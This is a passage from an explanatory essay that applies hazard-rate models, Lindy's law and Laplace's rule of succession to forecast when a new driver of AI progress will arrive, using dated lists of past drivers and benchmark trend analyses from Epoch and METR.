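# Hazard models for the arrival of a new driver of AI progress

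## What does it mean to give the next AI driver a hazard rate?

A hazard model is a statistical model of how long it takes for an event to happen. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, which measures how likely the event is in the next short stretch of time, given that it hasn't happened yet. Actuaries use hazard models for deaths and engineers use them for the failure of machine parts, but they can also describe the wait for the next driver of progress in artificial intelligence (AI). A driver is a method or input whose improvement accounts for most AI progress over some period. Examples include deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) and the scaling up of transformers (the network design behind today's language models). A more recent example is test-time reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers.

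Very few people have built such a model for drivers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, noted that there had been few attempts to model AI progress of any kind and that discontinuous progress was a particular difficulty. Most hazard-style forecasts published since then are about a different event, the arrival of human-level AI, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI).

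A model of drivers is useful because extrapolating a trend depends on assumptions about them. A forecaster who fits a curve to past AI progress and extends it to, say, 2032 assumes either that the present driver will keep producing gains until then or that a successor will arrive before it stops. People have studied a good deal whether chips, data and money will allow the present driver to last. But forecasters seldom estimate the chance that a successor will arrive in time, which depends on when someone makes a discovery that nobody has made yet.

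For the airspeed record, the bet that a new technology would arrive was right several times and then wrong. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, counts three or four generations of aircraft technology behind the record. Engineers improved each generation until it reached its limits, and then a better one took over. The last, the ramjet, reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h. Nobody had enough economic or regulatory reason to develop anything better, so the record stands. Extrapolating from the earlier generations would have predicted a higher speed.

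Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* is more relaxed about AI. It argues that new paradigms have let scaling continue after old ones faded, and that if language models hit a wall, the leading labs would be confused for a few months, try proposals they already have, and resume where they left off. That may be right, but it amounts to saying that the hazard rate of a successor becomes very high as soon as a driver fails. The support for this is that successors have come before, which was also true in aviation before progress there stalled.

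### From a rate to a probability

An arrival is the dated event at which a new driver appears. Dating it requires an explicit rule, because the first paper, the first product and the first year of wide use can be years apart. An arrival also may not show up as a jump on a graph. A commenter on *A Bear Case*, a sceptical LessWrong essay about language models, pointed out that a plot of language-model error over time shows basically no discontinuity when transformers arrive, only a possible change of slope. If a new driver took over just as the old one slowed, the trend would stay smooth, which is partly why it looks safer than it is.

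The hazard rate, h(t), is the probability per unit of time that the next driver arrives at time t, given that it has not arrived before then. The survival function, S(t), is the probability that it has not arrived by time t. Each function determines the other.

Cut the wait into short slices of length Δ. The chance of an arrival within one slice, if none has come before it, is about h(t)Δ, so the chance of getting through the slice with no arrival is about 1 − h(t)Δ. To be still waiting at the end of the slice, the world must have been waiting at its start and then got through it:

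S(t + Δ) ≈ S(t) × (1 − h(t)Δ)

Subtract S(t) from both sides, divide by Δ and let Δ shrink to zero. What remains is dS/dt = −h(t)S(t): the survival probability drains away at a speed proportional to the hazard and to however much survival is left. Dividing by S(t) turns the left side into the rate of change of ln S(t), which therefore equals −h(t). At the start S(0) = 1, whose logarithm is zero. Adding up the changes from then on gives

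S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

The chance that no new driver has arrived by time t is e raised to the power of minus the total hazard between now and t. Statisticians call this total the cumulative hazard.

When the hazard rate is constant, the cumulative hazard is the rate times the time. At an illustrative rate of 0.18 a year, the cumulative hazard over five years is 0.18 × 5 = 0.9. The chance of no arrival in that time is e^(−0.9), or about 41%, so the chance of at least one is about 59%. Over a single year, the chance of at least one arrival is 16.5%, a little below the 18% a reader might expect from the rate.

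Multiplying a hazard rate of 0.18 a year by five years gives 0.9, which is the average number of arrivals in five years if arrivals continue at that rate. The chance of at least one arrival is lower, about 59%, because the average counts repeat arrivals. About 37% of possible five-year periods contain exactly one arrival, about 23% contain two or more, and about 41% contain none. A hazard rate can exceed 1 because it measures the average number of arrivals per year, so a rate of 2 a year describes something that happens about every six months.

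The formula can also convert a probability into a hazard rate. An even chance that a successor arrives within five years implies an average rate of −ln(1 − 0.5)/5, or about 0.14 a year. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the same relationship for a risk from AI, where a cumulative hazard of ln 4 corresponds to a 75% chance that the event happens at some point along a full-speed path.

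Converting loose claims about breakthroughs into hazard rates makes them easier to compare. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that massive, trend-breaking breakthroughs come more like every ten years than every couple of years, at least in the automation of software engineering. As constant rates, these are 0.1 and 0.5 a year, which give a 39% and a 92% chance of at least one breakthrough within five years. But the ten-year figure can't simply serve as the rate for new drivers, because breakthroughs that push progress above the trend are rarer than drivers that merely sustain it, and according to the post, the existing trend already includes some substantial advances.

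A hazard rate lets us calculate the chance that the present driver runs out before a successor arrives. If it has four good years left and successors arrive at a rate of 0.18 a year, that chance is e^(−0.72), or about 49%.

### What the process remembers

A hazard rate describes the wait for a single arrival. Drivers come in sequence, so a model also has to specify what happens to the rate after each arrival and what else the rate may depend on. Much of the difference between the standard models is in how the rate depends on past arrivals.

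Wrong-number calls to a household are a fair example of a constant-rate Poisson process. The chance of one in the next hour is the same whatever the date, and whether the last one came ten minutes or three weeks ago. If drivers arrive this way at a rate of 0.18 a year, the average wait for the next one is about five and a half years and the median a little under four. Both figures are the same whenever the forecaster starts counting, even after nine years without a new driver.

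Customer arrivals at a bakery can be modeled as a Poisson process with a changing rate. Customers come in faster at eight in the morning than at three in the afternoon, but one arrival doesn't change when the next is likely to come. For AI, the rate might depend on the research budget instead of the time of day. Another commenter on *A Bear Case* argued that scaling through ever larger funding will falter around 2030 and then slow to the pace of chip improvement. To the extent that scaling produces advances, this argument implies a changing rate, with transformative advances more likely before 2030 than after.

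The shape of the change matters less for some questions than for others. Here are three invented rates that all average 0.18 over the first five years:

| Hazard rate per year | Arrival within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.18 | 30% | 59% | 72% |
| Starts at 0.10, rises by 0.032 a year | 23% | 59% | 77% |
| Starts at 0.26, falls by 0.032 a year | 37% | 59% | 65% |

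They agree exactly at five years, because the probability of arrival by then depends only on the total hazard up to that date. A forecaster needs to know whether the rate is rising or falling only when asking about other dates, such as two or seven years.

In a renewal process, the gaps between events are independent draws from one distribution, and each event resets the clock to zero. An example is a light bulb that is replaced whenever it burns out. The hazard depends on the current bulb's age but not on how long earlier bulbs lasted. The hazard may rise with age, as it does for bulbs because their filaments weaken. It may also fall with age, which is the pattern behind Lindy's law, the rule that the expected remaining wait grows with the wait so far. If the hazard is constant, the renewal process is a constant-rate Poisson process.

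Which of these suits AI depends partly on how finely one divides a discovery into ideas. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) model research ideas as arriving after memoryless waits, and they warn that what counts as one idea is a modelling choice. If several memoryless stages are counted as one idea, the wait for the whole is generally no longer memoryless. Suppose a driver needs two ideas in succession, each arriving at a rate of 0.36 a year, so that the average total wait is the same five and a half years as before. The chance of an arrival in the first year drops from 16.5% to 5%, because both ideas would have to arrive within that year. The hazard starts at zero, reaches about 0.23 after five years and rises slowly towards 0.36. So a field can be "due" after all if preliminary discoveries have been accumulating unseen. The transformer may have had a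 history of this kind. Readers of *A Bear Case* disputed whether it was a single step, and one noted that attention, its central mechanism, was already important in machine translation three years earlier.

### More effort, fewer ideas

*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) sets out two opposed hypotheses from the literature about the hazard rate. In the growth theory of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, technical advances arrive at random, at a rate that rises with research spending and the number of researchers. In later growth models, researchers find the best ideas first, so the arrival rate of innovations declines. Both effects can operate at once. Suppose that research effort doubles between one driver and the next, which by itself would raise the hazard by 40%, while the discovery just made leaves the remaining ones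 harder and lowers it by 30%. The new rate is 1.4 × 0.7 = 0.98 of the old one, so an observer would see a nearly constant rate even though both effects are strong. The dispute is therefore about which effect is larger and whether the balance between them will last.

A Poisson process with a changing rate can represent growing effort, as long as the effort doesn't respond to discoveries. None of the processes above can represent exhaustion as they stand. If each arrival makes the next harder, the rate depends on how many arrivals there have been, but the rate of a Poisson process doesn't depend on past arrivals, and the rate of a renewal process depends only on the time since the last one. The model that Li and colleagues use has the right structure, though they built it for the opposite case. Each idea multiplies the capability of AI systems, and the rate of new ideas is a power of that capability,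 so the rate changes by a step with each idea. The steps go up if the exponent is positive, as it might be if AI did its own research, and down if it is negative.

### A new driver is not human-level AI

The best-known forecast built on this kind of reasoning is Tom Davidson's 2021 report on AGI for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. It treats the development of AGI as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. In the simplest version, each calendar year is a trial. After N failures, the estimated chance for the next trial is 1/(N + m), where 1/m is the chance Davidson would have given the first trial, based on how long comparable projects took. With m = 100 and a start in 1956, the estimate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 164 after 64 years without AGI. Davidson also allowed for growth in researcher numbers and computing power, and his central estimate was an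 8% chance of AGI by 2036.

In Davidson's set-up, the true chance of success per trial never changes, but his estimate of it falls because each year without success is evidence that the task was hard all along. Likewise, if a forecast for the next driver declines with waiting, ideas may be running out, or the forecaster may only be learning how hard drivers always were to find. Epoch AI's guide to the report, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), lists the constant chance per trial among the report's main weaknesses, while noting that one of Davidson's extensions relaxes this assumption.

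AGI and the next driver are different events and need different evidence. AGI has never arrived, so Davidson had no successes to count and relied on analogies, such as ambitious technologies in other sciences. Drivers have arrived several times, so a forecaster can measure a few gaps between them. Neither event implies the other, since the current driver might reach AGI without a successor, or AGI might require several new drivers.

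Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy drastically, as requiring n technical breakthroughs, with one trial a month and n itself uncertain. The value of n matters a lot. At the constant rate of 0.18 a year, the chance of AGI within five years would be 59% if it came with the very next driver, 23% if it took two drivers, and 6% if it took three. Maresca's paper can't supply the driver rate, because he fitted his curves to existing forecasts of when transformative AI will come. The households in his model also update only on the fact that it hasn't come yet, not on how many breakthroughs they have seen. The breakthroughs give the curve a sensible shape, but nobody has checked them against real ones.

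A new driver also takes time to reach its full effect. The transformer dates from 2017, and ChatGPT, the first commercially successful product built on it, came five years later. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* attributes most of that delay to scaling up, which the industry has now done, and concludes that a lab could give a new paradigm found in 2030 enormous computing power almost at once. That is plausible for a method that runs on the hardware already installed, but a driver that needed different chips, or a kind of data nobody has collected, could take years to show up in the trend.

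## Which past events count as arrivals of a new driver?

Estimating a hazard rate from history requires a list of past arrivals with a date for each, and people who have drawn up such lists disagree about which events to include and when they happened. For example, it is hard to say when the transformer arrived as a driver, because five years passed between its introduction and ChatGPT's release.

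In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, listed six landmark discoveries that led to modern language models. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar 2023) divides the history of AI into four paradigms. The table's last column is a shorter list that starts from deep learning and keeps only what followed it.

| Date | Alexander's landmarks | Dhar's paradigms | Drivers since 2010 |
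|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | Neural networks | | |
| Mid-1960s | | Expert systems | |
| 1967 | Multilayer perceptron | | |
| Late 1980s and 1990s | | Machine learning | |
| 2010 | Modern deep learning | Deep learning (no date given) | Starting point |
| 2017 | Transformer, language models | | Scaled transformers |
| 2020 to 2023 | | General-purpose pre-trained models | |
| 2022 | Human feedback, chatbots | | Human feedback, chatbots |
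| 2024 | Chain of thought, test-time computing | | Test-time reasoning |

A multilayer perceptron is a neural network with at least one layer of units between its input and output. "Human feedback" is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model further using people's ratings of its answers. Expert systems applied if-then rules that engineers had extracted from specialists such as doctors.

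Alexander leaves out expert systems, although Dhar dates their era from the mid-1960s to the late 1980s. They have a better claim to count as a driver than the multilayer perceptron, because they led the field in that period, while the perceptron became important only decades after it was introduced. The omission suits Alexander's question, which was how recent a common ancestor AGI might share with today's language models. But a list of ancestors omits drivers that led to dead ends, so it has too few arrivals in the early decades for estimating how often drivers arrive.

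Dhar took his criterion from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science. A field changes paradigm when its methods fail on more and more of the problems researchers care about, and attention moves to methods that cope better. In the journal version of *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, each shift relieves a bottleneck. Writing experts' knowledge down as rules was slow, so researchers turned to algorithms that found the rules in data. Those algorithms needed people to pick out the relevant features by hand, and deep learning removed much of that work. Pre-trained models then removed the need to build a separate system for every task. Dhar treats the transformer as a form of deep network, not a separate shift, and he finished his list too early to consider test-time reasoning. He counts three shifts in about sixty years, compared with Alexander's six landmarks in about seventy.

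### Invention, demonstration and take-over

Dhar's latest paradigm could be dated to 2020 or 2023. The abstract of his 2023 preprint names GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, as the sign of the change. The journal article opens with AI capturing the world's attention in 2023. Both dates are reasonable, but most people noticed the change in 2023, three years after GPT-3 demonstrated it.

An arrival could mean the invention of a method, the first system that demonstrated its power, or the point when it took over in mainstream products. For the transformer, those dates are 2017 (the paper), 2020 (GPT-3) and 2022 (ChatGPT). For reasoning, the method dates from 2022, when researchers published chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first prominent model explicitly trained in such reasoning, in September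 2024. Reasoning models took over soon after. Epoch AI classifies every model released after GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as a reasoning model.

| Dating rule | Transformer | Reasoning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | 2017 | 2022 | 5 years |
| Demonstration | 2020 | 2024 | 4 years |
| Take-over | 2022 | 2025 | 3 years |

Alexander's list mixes these rules. He dates the transformer by its paper, but chatbots and test-time computing by their products. If every arrival is dated by take-over, the transformer and the chatbot become a single arrival in 2022, because ChatGPT brought the transformer to a mass public. If every arrival is dated by invention, reasoning moves back to 2022 and human feedback to 2017, the year researchers published both that method and the transformer. Either choice changes the gaps since 2010, which are seven, five and two years on his list. Starting from AlexNet, the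 2012 network that made deep learning's reputation in image recognition, would also cut the first gap from seven years to five.

Dating by invention has another drawback for forecasters, who can only recognize an invention as a new driver in retrospect. Dhar's list of August 2023 has no entry for chain-of-thought prompting, which was already a year old. Similarly, someone may have already published the next driver, so the current wait may be over without anyone knowing. Dating by take-over avoids this problem and suits a forecaster who wants to know whether a trend will hold. Dating by invention is better for studying what research effort produces, because the effort came before the invention.

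### Dating a driver from capability data

One way to date an arrival is to look for a bend in a measure of AI capability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. It starts with 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and keeps only those that set a new record, which leaves 17 points. It then fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, trying 5,000 possible dates for the breakpoint and keeping the one with the smallest total squared error.

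The best-fitting breakpoint was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before it and by 15.5 after it. The bent line did better than a straight one on two standard scores that penalise extra parameters, by factors of 13.5 and 5.7. The second factor is decent but not overwhelming evidence for a bend. The date is much less certain than it looks. When Epoch refitted the lines to resampled data, 90% of the breakpoints fell between March 2023 and August 2024.

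That range ends before OpenAI released o1-preview, which counts against crediting reasoning models with the change. A LessWrong post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, finds the same problem in a different measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The post dates the start of the faster trend to February or March 2024 and places several non-reasoning models on it. Epoch's estimate from METR's data was October 2024, more than half a year later.

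A trend fit that allows a bend but no jump can date an abrupt arrival too early. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well eight kinds of curve predicted later data on four measures. On three of them, the best predictor was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with a sudden jump between them and a trend two to three times as steep for reasoning models. In Epoch's September 2026 update, the line for reasoning models is about 4.9 points above the other on the day of o1-preview's release and climbs about 7.7 points a year faster. Traced backwards, the lines cross in late January 2024, so a fit that forces them to meet can make an abrupt arrival in September look like a bend many months earlier.

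But this can't be the whole explanation, because progress also sped up among non-reasoning models. In Epoch's September figures, their record rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points in the following year. Commenters on the LessWrong post suggested reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a program can check, such as code that must pass tests. Labs may have begun doing this before they sold anything as a reasoning model. A list that records only years would still put the arrival in 2024, whichever method caused the speed-up.

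Epoch's evidence also supports something narrower than a general speed-up. A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, though that measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that accelerated lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where labs can check answers automatically, and other accelerating curves also fitted those three well. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, raises the possibility that Epoch's index and METR's horizons share a measurement artefact, in which case their agreement would prove little.

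METR's scale is uneven in the relevant range. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems. A rise from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes and o1-preview's about 22, so the models released around the supposed bend fall in this range. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the results also grow more sensitive to analysts' choices as models exhaust the tasks. Correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older ones less.

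### Reasoning as a curve of its own

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, used METR's horizons to separate two drivers explicitly. In their model, a system's horizon depends on the product of two quantities:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow an S-curve over time. Growth starts slowly, speeds up until an inflection point, then levels off. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each ability contributes, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. Because the terms multiply, a second curve that takes off as the first flattens can keep the total growing almost exponentially, as in the airspeed example from the previous section. Growth ends when the last curve flattens and no new one has arrived.

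Ge and colleagues fitted their model to 15 record-setting AI models. The base curve passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, about ten weeks after o1-preview, and the reasoning curve was projected to pass its inflection point on 6 June 2026. Their model's average squared error was 204, against 340 for METR's exponential. They say this comparison isn't rigorous, because their model has more parameters, each fit minimised a different quantity, and they tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

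A single S-curve with no reasoning term had an error of only 27, using three parameters instead of the larger model's six. The comparison favoured it because it was the only curve fitted directly to minimise that error. Even so, the data on their own gave little reason to add a second driver. Ge and colleagues added one because they knew from other sources that reasoning training had begun, and they marked by hand which models had it. Their model can therefore show what follows if reasoning was a new driver in 2024, but it can't be used to establish that it was.

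The same weakness affects their forecasts. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable curves to METR's newer data and found that they agreed about the past but diverged sharply about the future. A reply to the LessWrong copy of the post argued that only a straight line on the logarithmic scale, or something slightly faster, would fit well on data going back to GPT-2 in 2019. The single S-curve put its inflection in June 2025, so growth should have slowed after that. METR's chart, which Nguyen and Fithian reproduce up to Claude Mythos in May 2026, still shows an exponential rise. That counts against the single S-curve but not against the two-curve version, whose forecast separates from METR's only after July 2026. The later conference version nevertheless has the firmer title *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

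A search for bends can miss the arrival of a new driver. Epoch's data begin in December 2021, so they don't cover 2010 or 2017, and a smooth transition between drivers produces no bend.

### Evolution or paradigm shift?

Under a stricter definition, no new driver has arrived since 2017. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) distinguish evolutions of the current paradigm from paradigm shifts. They define the current paradigm as training a large transformer to predict human-made data, fine-tuning it, partly by reinforcement learning, and then having it reason during use to improve its performance. Evolutions are improvements that a large community is already pursuing on frontier-scale models, such as letting models keep learning after training. A shift is something like a completely new architecture or training procedure. The researchers consider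 shifts nearly impossible to predict, and expect them mostly once the current paradigm has reached its limits.

Human feedback and test-time reasoning both fit that description of the current paradigm, so counting only paradigm shifts leaves one arrival since 2010, the transformer, instead of three. By that count, the wait for the next has lasted nine years instead of two. Both counts are valid because they answer different questions. Getting past some fundamental limit of transformers might take a paradigm shift, but a driver, as defined here, only has to account for most of the progress for a while, and an evolution of the current paradigm can do that.

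Reasoning seems to qualify on this looser test, even though the architecture is the same. According to Genewein and colleagues, the later training stages, often built on artificial reinforcement-learning tasks, have begun over the last year to match or exceed pre-training in computing cost. They also attribute the gains in algorithmic efficiency, about threefold a year over the past decade, largely to the accumulation of many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. A hazard model of new drivers leaves out the progress that comes from these small changes.

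### Why recent steps crowd the list

Counted from 1956, Alexander's landmarks come after gaps of 11, 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. Some of this apparent acceleration may be real, since the field has grown enormously. But a list written in 2026 would show acceleration even if arrivals had been steady, because its author remembers recent steps in more detail than old ones. This is a form of hindsight bias. Nobody yet knows which recent steps will look minor in thirty years, so they all go in, whereas most of the old ones have already been merged or dropped.

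The clearest case is the 43-year gap in Alexander's list between 1967 and 2010, where Dhar places an entire paradigm, the turn to machine learning. If that turn is dated to 1990, the gap splits into 23 and 20 years. At the recent end, human feedback has its own entry, though its effect on capability is doubtful. OpenAI released InstructGPT, a language model trained with human feedback, in 2022, and the LessWrong post on METR's trend points out that this was well before the trend changed. Human feedback made models usable as chatbots, which matters a great deal commercially, but people in 2050 may not rank it alongside deep learning.

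A made-up example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose notable steps have always come once every two years, and the chance that a step appears on a list falls to 37% after ten years and 14% after twenty. On average, the list will then contain 3.2 steps from the latest decade, 1.2 from the one before and 0.4 from the one before that, with about five in all over seventy years. Alexander's list since 1956 has three, one and none in those decades, and five in all. Steady progress and ordinary forgetting could therefore produce his list without any acceleration. The figures were chosen to match his list, so the example shows only that the dates can't rule out this explanation.

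### Two lists for the calculations

The calculations in later sections use two lists, with dates rounded to whole years.

| List | Counting starts | Arrivals | Completed gaps in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 1956 | 1967, 2010, 2017, 2022, 2024 | 11, 43, 7, 5, 2 |
| Short | 2010 | 2017, 2022, 2024 | 7, 5, 2 |

The long list is Alexander's. It starts in 1956, the conventional founding year of the field and the start of Davidson's count for AGI, and treats the neural networks of the 1950s as the field's starting point. The short list starts in 2010 because deep learning arrived then, and it doesn't count deep learning as an arrival because that would inflate the rate. Both lists keep Alexander's mixed dating rules and the doubtful entry for 2022, and both treat the gap since 2024 as not yet ended.

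The short list is the most recent part of the long one, so similar forecasts from the two wouldn't be independent confirmation. A trend test on either list, which a later section attempts, would have the same hindsight bias because it uses the same dates.

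## How soon would the next driver come if only past dates are used?

The simplest forecast of the next arrival uses only the date of the last one, leaving out money, researchers and everything else about AI. It is a useful baseline because a forecaster with a more detailed model should be able to explain why their answer differs.

### Nine years since the transformer

Lindy's law turns the time since the last arrival into a probability. If a years have passed, the chance of waiting more than another t years is

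a / (a + t)

Setting t equal to a gives one half, so the median wait equals the time already elapsed. The wait has a 25% chance of being less than a third of the elapsed time and a 25% chance of being more than three times the elapsed time.

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander applies this rule to the transformer, which was nine years old when he wrote. The rule gives a median wait of another nine years for an equally revolutionary paradigm, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For an advance as revolutionary as deep learning, which was sixteen years old, the median wait is sixteen years, with a 25% chance that it comes within about five. Alexander argues that people who think AGI must be far off because it needs a new paradigm should, even if it does need one, give that paradigm a 25% chance of arriving in the next three to five years.

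Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* explains the rule with a geyser. A visitor who reads that it last erupted 100,000 years ago shouldn't expect an eruption within the hour, because the visit would have to fall at the very end of an enormous gap. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is likely. Suppose the visitor arrives at a random point in the gap between eruptions, so that the fraction of the gap already past is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If a is the time since the last eruption, the remaining wait is longer than t when that fraction is below a/(a + t), which has probability a/(a + t).

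The essay uses the same rule to estimate how long the AI scaling trend will last. If the trend began in 2019, it is seven years old, and the chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

Lindy's law often refers to the average remaining wait, which changes the forecast. Under the formula above, very long waits are so likely that the average is infinite. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, instead starts from an average remaining lifetime proportional to age and derives a distribution in which very long lifetimes are rarer. If the average remaining wait equals the elapsed time a, the chance of waiting more than t is (a/(a + t))². After nine years, the average wait is another nine years, but the median is only 3.7. The chance of an arrival within five years is 59%, compared with 36% under Alexander's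 version. A claim that the next paradigm is "nine years away on average" could refer to either version.

### What knowing the date changes

The geyser argument has a weakness that *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* identifies in a similar rule, which the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott applied to the Berlin Wall when it was eight years old. The assumption that the observer's moment isn't special supports the rule only while the observer doesn't know the present age. Once they learn it, they should take their earlier beliefs about how long such things last, rule out every duration shorter than the age, and rescale the probabilities of the rest.

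For example, someone who meets a woman of unknown age might guess that she is as likely to be in the first half of her life as the second. If she then says she is 90, the same guess would imply an even chance of her living to 180, which is wrong.

Using Lindy's law for drivers therefore means assuming, before considering how long it has been since the last driver, that the chance of a gap longer than x years is proportional to 1/x. That assumption is defensible for someone with no idea whether drivers come every month or every century, but Alexander's list contains several completed gaps, which are evidence of the usual length.

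Readers of his essay objected that the rule would have done badly in the past. In 2009, 42 years after the multilayer perceptron, it would have given a median of another 42 years, and deep learning arrived the next year. In 2011 it would have given a median of one year until the next advance, which took six. Individual misses like these don't refute the rule. Its median was too short from 1967 to 1988 and too long from then until 2010, so it erred in each direction for half of the gap. But a forecaster can't tell from the rule which half they are in.

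The choice of starting event matters even more.

| Clock starts with | Years elapsed | 25% chance within | Median wait | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 24% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 36% |
| Human feedback, 2022 | 4 | 1.3 years | 4 years | 56% |
| Test-time reasoning, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 71% |

Counting from 2024 instead of 2017 cuts the median wait from nine years to two. Alexander counts from 2017 because he is asking about a paradigm as big as the transformer. For the next driver of any size, 2024 is the natural start, but the 71% then depends entirely on one recent date.

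### Counting every arrival

A forecaster can use more of the record by assuming that drivers arrive at a constant rate and estimating that rate from the number of arrivals. The traditional tool is Laplace's rule of succession, under which the chance of success on the next trial, after S successes in N trials, is (S + 1)/(N + 2).

The historical record isn't divided into trials, so the forecaster has to choose a trial length, and the answer can depend on that choice. Nine years have passed since the transformer without an equally large advance. If they count as a single trial, Laplace's rule gives a two-thirds chance of another nine years without one. If they count as nine yearly trials, the chance is 10/19, or about 53%. As the trials get shorter, the chance approaches 50%.

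Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, traced this problem to the rule's prior assumptions. In their example, two seismologists forecast earthquakes in a region that has had none for ten years. Ada treats the decade as one trial, which implies a prior chance of 50% that a decade passes without earthquakes. Byron treats it as ten yearly trials, which implies a prior chance of 1 in 11. Their forecasts differ after the same record because they started from different beliefs.

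Sevilla and Erdil's remedy is to drop trials and work with the arrival rate λ. They use a scale-free prior, a starting belief that is the same whether time is measured in years or months. Only a weight proportional to 1/λ has this property. It makes a rate between 0.01 and 0.1 a year as plausible as one between 0.1 and 1.

The forecast then takes three steps. At a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing n arrivals in T years is proportional to λⁿe^(−λT). Multiplying by the prior gives the updated weight on each rate, λⁿ⁻¹e^(−λT). The chance of no arrival in the next t years at a given rate is e^(−λt), and averaging this over all rates with those weights gives

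(T / (T + t))ⁿ

The short list has three arrivals after 2010, in a window of about 16.9 years. The chance of no arrival in the next five years is (16.9/21.9)³, or 46%, so the chance of at least one is about 54%.

Lindy's law, starting from the transformer, gives 34% to 36%, depending on whether the wait so far counts as nearly ten years or nine. The short list gives 54%, partly because it also counts human feedback and reasoning. Lindy's formula is the same as the one above with one arrival in nine years, a rate of 0.11 a year. The short list has three arrivals, one every 5.6 years, or about 0.18 a year. Replacing nine years with 5.6 in Lindy's formula raises the chance from 36% to 47%. The rest of the rise, to 54%, comes from having three arrivals instead of one, which makes very slow rates less plausible.

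If forecasters knew the rate was exactly 0.18, the chance of an arrival would be 59%, as in the earlier examples. Uncertainty about the rate lowers that chance, because slow rates raise the probability of a long wait more than equally plausible fast rates reduce it.

The long list, with five arrivals in 70.9 years, gives a chance of only 29% under the same formula. Nearly all of the difference comes from the decades before 2010. One reader of Alexander's essay went further and proposed judging each kind of advance by how long it took last time. Deep learning came 43 years after the multilayer perceptron, so by that reasoning a comparable advance should take about as long again. With one arrival in those 43 years plus the sixteen since, the formula gives an 8% chance of another advance as big as deep learning within five years, while Lindy's law gives 24%. Alexander answered that recent breakthroughs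 deserve more weight because conditions may have changed. This is plausible, but it means he doesn't believe the rate was constant over the whole period, and a forecaster then needs some way to decide how far back to look.

### One imaginary arrival

The scale-free prior fails when there have been no arrivals (n = 0), because the formula then puts the chance of an arrival at zero, however long the forecaster waits. Sevilla and Erdil fix this by adding one imaginary arrival to the count. The chance of no arrival in the next t years then becomes T/(T + t), which is Lindy's law. Alexander chose to start the clock at the transformer, so the transformer doesn't count as evidence, and his forecast rests on nine years without an arrival plus the imaginary one.

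For consistency, they recommend adding the imaginary arrival even when there are real ones. Adding it to the short list gives four arrivals instead of three, which raises the chance of another within five years from 54% to 65%. Ordinary Laplace's rule also gives 65% for the short list, with either yearly or monthly trials. So the time unit hardly matters here, but the choice of prior changes the estimate by about ten points.

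Sevilla and Erdil's figures for large earthquakes in Chile show how much data it takes to reduce this effect. With the last three earthquakes, the scale-free prior gave a 62% chance of another within 7.5 years, and Laplace's rule with monthly trials gave 76%. With fourteen earthquakes going back to 1906, the gap shrank from 14 percentage points to about five. The list of past AI drivers is about as short as the three-earthquake record.

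The lower figure, 54%, is the safer one for drivers. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the imaginary arrival makes low rates look unlikely even without evidence against them, so their rule is a poor guide when the record is short and a long wait is likely. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a LessWrong post, objects to the original rule on similar grounds, because that rule gives an unprecedented event a 50% chance of happening in the first time step. The post recommends a lower starting chance based on comparable cases, which is how Davidson set up his yearly trials for AGI.

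### Is the next driver overdue?

In a renewal model, unlike a constant-rate one, the time since the last arrival can matter. A common choice for the gap between arrivals is the Weibull distribution, in which the chance that a gap lasts longer than t is

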